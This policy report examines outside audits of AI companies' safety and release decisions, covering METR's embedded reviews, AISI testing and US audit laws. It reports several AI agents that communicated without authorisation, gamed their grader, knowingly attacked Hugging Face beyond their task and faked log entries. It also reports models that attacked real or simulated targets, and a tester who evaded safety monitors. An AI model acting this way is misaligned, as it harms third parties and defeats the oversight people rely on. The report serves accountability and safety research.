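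The restriction didn't last. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access and that he was "very confident" it could test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

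The institute has since tested at least one new OpenAI model. On December 1, it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), which reports tests of both models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The paper came out about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, so it doesn't establish that the institute had the model before release. The minister's announcement also left open whether Anthropic would now hand over Mythos 5.1.

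A British law giving the institute a right to test might not have prevented any of this. In June, the US had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If it did so again, Britain could order Anthropic to hand over a model that the US had barred it from exporting.

The dispute was also only about testing models. Full access would have shown the institute how Mythos 5.1 behaved, but not what Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer knew when the company approved it. Companies that can suspend a well-established testing arrangement within weeks could presumably suspend access to their decision files just as fast, and would have more reason to, because those files are more embarrassing.

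### What invited audits are good for

When a company chooses the occasion for an audit, that choice weakens a clean result much more than a bad one, because a serious fault is real whatever the occasion. Auditors given voluntary access have found several such faults, including the monitoring flaws that METR found at Anthropic.

The UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published the incident in August 2026, and Anthropic examined all nine cases in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which it released alongside an independent report. Anthropic's decision to publish a study of its own model's misbehaviour suggests that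 it did not expect only praise from outside testers.

The incident also improved the testers' methods. The institute had deliberately left the exercise connected to the internet, as was its standard practice, but has since stopped doing so. When it tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, it had other AI models simulate the whole exercise so that nothing could reach a real target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to block such attacks, so the result measures what the model would attempt, not what users could get it to do. An auditor of the release decision would then ask whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had this result before the launch and how it responded.

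The chance to make these mistakes early, and by agreement, is a good reason not to wait for legislation. Companies and auditors can work out what a useful request looks like, which records exist and how to protect secrets. A legislature that imposed audits before anyone had done this might write a poor checklist into law. Staff may also trust an auditor the company invited with things they would tell an inspector only through a lawyer. But that trust also gives the auditor a reason to soften criticism, and a company that benefits from looking cooperative may never feel ready to move beyond pilots.

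### Making an invitation hard to withdraw

A company can give up most of its control over the audit in advance, without any new law. The most valuable concession would be to let the auditor choose which decisions to examine from a complete inventory of launches. In the earlier example, an auditor who picked three of the ten decisions at random would have a 71% chance of finding at least one flawed decision, compared with about 25% if the three came from those the company thought were sound.

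The agreement could also set the timing of audits. It might require one every six months, another within two weeks of a serious incident or the release of a new flagship model, and two unannounced visits a year. The auditor should be able to extend a visit, up to an agreed limit, when new evidence turns up. The agreement needs to define "serious incident" and "flagship model", because otherwise the company could avoid an audit by calling a new model an update.

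The cancellation terms need equal care because a company that can cancel freely can escape all the others. The agreement could require six months' notice and a vote of the board of directors for cancellation, and let the auditor announce immediately if the company cancelled or refused a visit. The company could also configure its deployment system to block a major launch until the auditor had received a copy of the decision file. The launch wouldn't need the auditor's approval, but refusing access would delay it.

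A public promise is weaker than a contract with the auditor. Amodei has said that Anthropic is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, but Anthropic could also drop that commitment on its own. An auditor could enforce a contract, though one hoping for more work from AI companies might hesitate to sue. A contract also wouldn't stop a government from asking the company to shut the auditor out.

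## Outside reviews carried out inside AI companies

Outsiders have worked inside at least two AI companies, with the companies' agreement. Charnock and colleagues count METR's review at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI that summer as the second. METR has also read confidential versions of Anthropic's risk reports and published its opinion of them. Although none of these reviewers set out to audit a release decision, their work is the best evidence of how much a company will show an outsider and what it does with the results.

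### Testing the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, trying to get past some of the monitoring software that flags suspicious activity by the company's AI agents. Anthropic uses these agents for its own work. They are models that carry out long tasks, such as writing software or running experiments, with little supervision.

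The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic later patched. METR (2026) judged that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's latest report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

METR's June 2026 progress report explains why the result was less alarming than it sounds. The tester, standing in for a misbehaving AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort", but the monitors couldn't see the tester's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks that monitors with access to these would have caught the tester almost immediately, and that a current model would therefore find the same attacks very hard. This conclusion depends on models continuing to plan in writing that a monitor can read. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI's Astra is already much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning.

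Few people have seen the full findings. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to only some of its own staff. The public accounts don't mention any test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, such as whether a person reads the alert in time. The review also didn't cover release decisions. METR's results would be relevant if Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had approved a model partly because these monitors were in place, but the review didn't examine what the officer knew.

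OpenAI later agreed to a similar exercise. METR reported in its *Updates* on October 22, 2026 that a METR employee and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had also found new vulnerabilities. Two tests are a small sample, but both revealed weaknesses that the companies' own staff had apparently missed.

### One set of questions for four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers more companies in less depth. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which ran from February 16 to March 16 and assessed whether AI agents inside a company could deliberately cause serious harm. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, and answered a detailed questionnaire about capabilities, monitoring and their own use of AI.

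METR organised its findings around what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether each company's controls would give them a chance. It found that the companies differ in how thoroughly they track the use of their own computing power. An agent with untracked computing power could keep working without anyone knowing.

Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. Anthropic repaired its monitors, but it is unclear what else the companies changed in response to the review.

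METR asked four companies the same questions, which makes it harder for any of them to talk only about its strengths. But a questionnaire mostly produces the company's own account. METR could compare the answers with its tests of the models, but during this period it tested live monitors only at Anthropic. Its questions were about the companies' internal use of AI, so the report does not assess how any of the four decides to launch a product.

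### The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had begun to communicate without authorisation. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

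Mistakes in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible. The agents looked for ways to fool the program that would mark their work, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood. They took no payment from OpenAI and spent six days on its premises, in three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI gave them the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data, but they couldn't search the company's infrastructure themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated.

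Many transcripts were too long for anyone to read in full, so the investigators used other AI agents to analyse them, which took roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Money alone doesn't solve the problem of having too much evidence because, as the investigators acknowledge, these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and their work was difficult to check.

How the investigators handled missing evidence is a useful model for other audits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the agents in their set had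 written well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor who traces launches back to decision files is testing for completeness in the same way.

They also found that agents had faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small experiments. Auditors normally worry that employees might alter the records, but at an AI company they also have to consider whether the models could have done it.

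#### What OpenAI kept out of scope

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with them on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. Fortune (2026) gives a narrower window, July 7 to 13, and nearly all the transcripts did date from that week. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, the company's own inquiry or its planned repairs. They also left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

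Readers therefore have an independent account of what the agents did, but they have to rely on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* for why OpenAI failed to stop them. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but METR and Redwood did not see the report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

OpenAI used its right to redact the investigators' report. It removed some figures and allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. The investigators say that, apart from the cuts they describe, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

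The redactions are less troubling than a footnote in which the investigators write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and the negotiation of redactions. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for their frankness, but their admission confirms that an invited auditor can feel pressure even without a fee.

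OpenAI afterwards extended its monitoring to more of its training and testing, according to Charnock and colleagues. The company would probably have done this even without METR and Redwood, because its agents had just attacked another business.

The incident also exposes a gap in audits that start from product launches. OpenAI describes the main model involved as a research prototype "not intended for release", so an inventory of public products would have left it out, and a review board that considers only releases would have had no reason to discuss it. An auditor should therefore also ask for a list of powerful internal models and find out who approved their use.

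### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also writes risk reports on how dangerous it believes its models are. METR has reviewed several of them, which is a more direct check on the company's safety judgement than testing a monitor.

Anthropic argued in its first sabotage risk report that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR obtained further confidential evidence in writing and in conversation. METR then reviewed two versions of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the later version generally clear but suggested further analysis in places.

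A more serious disagreement followed in May 2026, over the risk that automated research and development could speed up the creation of more powerful AI so much that safety work falls behind. Anthropic had judged this risk partly by surveying staff about how they used its models. In its review, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and cited earlier research showing that people often misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked a middle possibility, in which AI speeds up research substantially before it can do all of it.

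METR could make these criticisms because it saw more than the public report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. Anthropic also shared the survey questions, some results of its monitoring for faster research, and an internal review of the report. The internal review may show an auditor whether Anthropic's own staff raised the same objections and how the company answered them. But it was a review of a risk report, whereas a decision file would also show who approved a particular launch and on what conditions.

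### The August 2026 report and the disagreement over a factor of two

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. The 186-page report covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence. It also disclosed that a gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

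METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research, so neither of its reviews covers the faulty filter. The filter would have been highly relevant to an auditor of operating effectiveness, because the safeguard was documented but not working properly throughout those eleven months.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on the confidential version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it made no redactions. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed some wording and improved one of its methods, but did not change its conclusions.

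METR had far more access for its work on automated research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. That is about 28 person-weeks, compared with three in March. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic again gave it free use of its models.

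The result was two publications on November 5. In the larger one, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

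The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a fair summary of the central estimate but leaves out how uncertain it is.

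#### What METR disputed

The second publication, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), assesses what Anthropic said in August. In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The size of the speedup matters because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for it. The review agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

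Anthropic's private report was less definite than its public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate of acceleration just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private report that it was "plausible" that the company exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

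Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, since its best estimate was below two and METR's range extends well above and below two. But a reader of the public report would have thought Anthropic was safely below its threshold, when the private figures were almost exactly at it. When a result is this close to a limit, saying which side it falls on, even accurately, can mislead readers more than admitting that nobody can tell.

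Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR's review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic did not concede in its explanation that the August statement was wrong.

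#### What Anthropic removed

Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was trying to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason here, because a detailed account of how Anthropic had accelerated its research could also show competitors how to do the same.

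METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the missing material affected METR's findings. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was all METR had. METR was also free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret it as a whole. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from the same data. A good remedy would be to let a second evaluation organisation see the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agrees, since this would reveal no more secrets to the public.

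### How close METR came to auditing a release decision

METR's November review of Anthropic's August report resembles an audit in four ways. METR judged the company against a threshold the company had set for itself. It had access to confidential evidence, and could compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it told the public. It also published a disagreement about whether the evidence supported the company's statement. The outside reviews in Anthropic's earlier policy were much narrower, covering only whether the right person received the right form.

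But METR reviewed a general judgement about risk, and a release decision involves more than that. Suppose Anthropic had launched a model in July partly because the company believed it hadn't crossed the threshold. An auditor of that launch would want to know who approved it, whether they had seen the estimate of almost two, whether anyone argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and whether the company had approved other launches on the same basis. METR's published findings don't include this information.

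METR published its review 113 days after July 15, the date to which its conclusion applies. By then Anthropic had launched at least two newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, so even an excellent review on this schedule would come too late for some decisions.

METR's pre-deployment evaluations take place close to a launch but with much less access. For METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic supplied scores on 212 tests, answered a questionnaire and made one employee available for an interview. METR could also test the model for ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text.

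The evaluation of the next version shows that access matters. METR recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, using remote access to the model and some information from Anthropic. When METR published its summary for Mythos 5.2 (2026) in November, it advised readers to consult its on-site assessment for a broader understanding, because that assessment drew on "much more internal information". Ideally, an auditor would have on-site access before the launch, so that the findings could still affect it.

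### From one-off reviews to embedded evaluators

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The 2026 wording that Charnock and colleagues quote covers tests of a model's capabilities and alignment but doesn't give outsiders access to the release approval process.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review of a risk report. When the August report appeared, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one, and he thought it should next time. A review requested by the Trust would depend less on management's goodwill than one arranged by Anthropic's executives, although the Trust is itself part of the company's governance.

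In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement, promising to embed evaluators at Anthropic and urging other frontier AI companies to accept them too. The evaluators would verify that a company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Altman soon made a similar commitment for OpenAI. If companies carried out Amodei's proposal in full, evaluators would need to see release approvals to verify that a company follows its release rules.

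#### What was in place by December

Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

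EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team had six members, who received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings but cannot veto METR's conclusions. These terms are clearly better than those for the misalignment review, which METR had agreed before the announcement. The November assessment shows how much a company can still remove without a veto.

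OpenAI had allowed the three-week test of its monitors by October. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, though Mowshowitz thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. By early December both companies had given evaluators access, but neither had publicly promised to show them every decision file or let them freely choose which launches to examine.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not hold Anthropic to account even with this access. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. He also considers METR too small for the job, and points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority.

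His last point is the hardest to answer, because METR can publish a disagreement but can't stop a launch or make Anthropic keep it on site. The charge about social ties is also serious, and financial auditors would face much stricter rules. But these ties don't seem to have kept METR from criticising Anthropic. It publicly rejected the reasoning in one of the company's risk reports in May and disputed another in November. METR has also been growing, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, but its size would still be a problem if every large developer wanted a permanent team.

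### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Much less is known about comparable access at the other large developers. Google and Meta gave METR non-public information and access to internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR's home page lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. This work goes beyond ordinary testing of a finished model, but METR's list of publications includes no on-site review at any of the three.

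Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", almost the same wording as Anthropic's. In 2026, one of Meta's models reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and compromised another company's systems. Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. METR has published no investigation of any of these incidents comparable to the one at OpenAI.

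Microsoft and xAI don't appear on METR's list of partners. Charnock and colleagues report that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and xAI's Elon Musk have expressed general support for embedded evaluators, but neither statement is an agreement with an evaluator. Any of these four companies could have arranged confidential reviews, but those would give the public no assurance.

### What each review reached

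The table covers the main reviews described above. "Models" means reviewers tested a model or studied its behaviour directly. "Safeguards" means they tested or examined the controls on it. A "written risk judgement" is the company's own argument about how dangerous its models are. "None reported" means METR has not publicly described seeing the file behind a particular release.

| Review | Models | Safeguards | Written risk judgement | Decision files |
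|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first sabotage report, October 2025 | No | On paper | Yes, including unredacted drafts | None reported |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | No | On paper | Yes, unredacted | None reported |
| Anthropic's internal monitoring, March 2026 | No | Yes, some live monitors | Partly, by comparing results with the sabotage report | No |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, four companies, February to March 2026 | Yes | Mainly through company answers; live tests only at Anthropic | No, METR made its own assessment | None reported |
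| Automated research in Anthropic's February report, May 2026 | No | No | Yes, with confidential evidence | No, but METR saw an internal review of the risk report |
| Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Yes, through transcripts | No, out of scope | No | No |
| Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 before release, published September and November 2026 | Yes | Only through company answers | No | No |
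| Misalignment in Anthropic's August report, October 2026 | No | On paper | Yes, from the confidential report alone | No |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring, October 2026 | No | Yes | No | None reported |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic and its August report, November 2026 | Yes, mainly through internal data | No | Yes, with extensive confidential evidence | None reported |

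## American laws and agreements on auditing AI developers

METR could review Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside only because both companies agreed to it. Illinois is the first American state to require the largest developers to undergo an annual independent audit, starting January 1, 2028. The requirement comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. California and New York require large developers to publish safety information but not to hire an auditor. Six companies have also voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire one.

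### Whom the Illinois Act covers

The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Operations used in later fine-tuning count towards the 10^26, so a company can't stay under that threshold by building a model in stages.

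The Act deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave thousands of people dangerous advice about medicines in separate conversations would fall outside this definition.

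The Act requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and protections "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company. This is the closest the Act comes to addressing internal review boards. It doesn't require a company to have one, or to give anyone the power to refuse a launch.

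Most of the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start on January 1, 2028. A company that first qualifies after that date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay gives auditors time to build the expertise they will need. Companies must retain an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

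### What the auditor sees and what the public gets

The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Gujarat's old system, in which polluting plants hired their own auditors and got many false reports, might well have met these conditions. The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

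The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. Decision files would presumably qualify, and internal messages about a disputed launch might too. The Act doesn't mention interviews or access to live systems, so an auditor may have to negotiate for both. To protect its secrets, the company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

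The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given the senior people responsible for those controls enough power. An auditor could therefore criticise a review board that executives routinely bypass, even if the framework allows this. The auditor must also disclose the audit's methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

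The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which should stop it from holding up the report until the product is obsolete. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it generally has to describe and justify each redaction. These grounds are narrower than those in Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, which would also let a company remove commercially sensitive and legally privileged material.

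State officials may not see much more than the public does. The company sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the same redactions apply to any copy they request. The company must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but the Act doesn't require it to keep the decision files behind the report that long.

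A company risks a civil penalty if it doesn't have the audit done, breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue, and the Act doesn't provide for an order to withdraw a model.

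### Would the audit reveal a product that skipped review?

In the earlier invented example, an executive let a product team skip the review of a model's second version, although the head of the review board had objected. The second version had a looser filter on requests about biological weapons.

The Act clearly covers biological weapons. If the company's framework promises a review before every deployment, the exemption breaches the framework, and the auditor would have to report the breach if it was material. But the auditor would first have to discover that the second version existed, and the Act doesn't require the company to provide a list of its launches.

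The Act creates a partial substitute. A company must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and an auditor could compare these reports with the review board's files. However, the company's own framework describes how it decides when a modification is substantial, and loosening a filter may leave the model unchanged. The version with the looser filter might then have neither a transparency report nor a decision file, so an auditor who compared the reports with the files would find nothing missing.

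A good auditor would ask for the deployment logs and argue that they were "reasonably necessary". The company might answer that the audit covers only frontier models and that it has already listed those. The auditor has to describe the audit's methods, so readers should be able to tell whether the company handed over the logs, unless the company redacts the description.

The table applies the same test to four kinds of launch.

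| What skipped internal review | Is it within the Act? | Would the audit reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new flagship model | Yes | Probably, because the model needs a public transparency report and the auditor can ask for the matching review |
| A version of that model with a looser filter for questions about biological weapons | Yes, if the framework covers such changes | Only if the auditor looks beyond the published list or someone mentions it |
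| A powerful model that only the company's staff use | Yes, if they use it extensively | Possibly, but no public report would lead the auditor to it |
| A memory feature or a looser medical filter | Usually not, because the risk isn't catastrophic | Only by accident |

The third row improves on audits that start from product launches. The research prototype in the Hugging Face incident was never meant for release, but the Act requires frameworks to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

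A company can also give an auditor fewer violations to find by promising less in its framework. For example, it could amend the framework to exempt minor updates, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The penalty for breaking a framework may encourage companies to write vague ones, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to do something "where appropriate".

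In this example, the head of the review board may be a better source than the auditor. An annual audit might not uncover the exemption until long after customers had started using the second version. The Act bars companies from retaliating against employees with safety responsibilities who report a violation to the attorney general. It also requires large developers to let these employees raise concerns anonymously, and to share the concerns with officers and directors at least quarterly.

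### California, New York and Virginia

Illinois based its Act on a California law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). It took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, but they don't have to let an independent auditor check them.

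In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait, so the law is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose how these work, and on public bodies to verify the disclosures. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". For release decisions, verification is clearly the weaker half of the law, since a published framework can describe an excellent review process without showing that anyone used it.

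New York nearly required audits before Illinois did. An earlier version of its RAISE Act would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year. After California passed SB 53, New York amended the act to align with it. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has no audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies mandatory audits as the most notable difference between Illinois's law and those of California and New York.

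Newsom signed two further California laws, both about the auditors, on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems and models. A state agency will convene working groups to set standards for these organizations. The agency must certify them by January 1, 2028, according to the article *California is deciding who may verify AI*, which the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney republished. McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary for developers.

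AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) defines this as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. This definition is broad enough to include a review board's procedures. It presumably doesn't include work such as METR's tests of Anthropic's monitors, which weren't meant to check whether Anthropic was obeying any law.

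The register won't exist when the first Illinois audits begin, so for up to a year auditors may check compliance with the Illinois Act without approval from any state.

Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors and to recommend a law. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. The Coalition favours audits and advised lawmakers in Illinois and California.

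| Law | Status in December 2026 | Must a developer have an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Yes, every year |
| California SB 813 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; certified organisations due by January 1, 2028 | No |
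| California AB 1405 | Signed; register due by January 1, 2029 | No, but only registered auditors may do the audits it covers |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted; licensing bill possible in early 2027 | No |

### The White House accord

At federal level, there is only an agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

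1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
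4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is close to the Three Lines Model that Schuett recommends for AI companies, with an outside auditor added. The third layer also covers whether the controls work in practice. But the controls are for monitoring models, and the accord doesn't list release approval among them, so an auditor could assess every monitor without checking whether a launch went through review. None of the four layers involves publishing the auditor's findings.

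The accord creates no legal obligations. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord mentions that the government may eventually turn the measures into laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", and that Trump's adviser David Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

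#### The December deadlines

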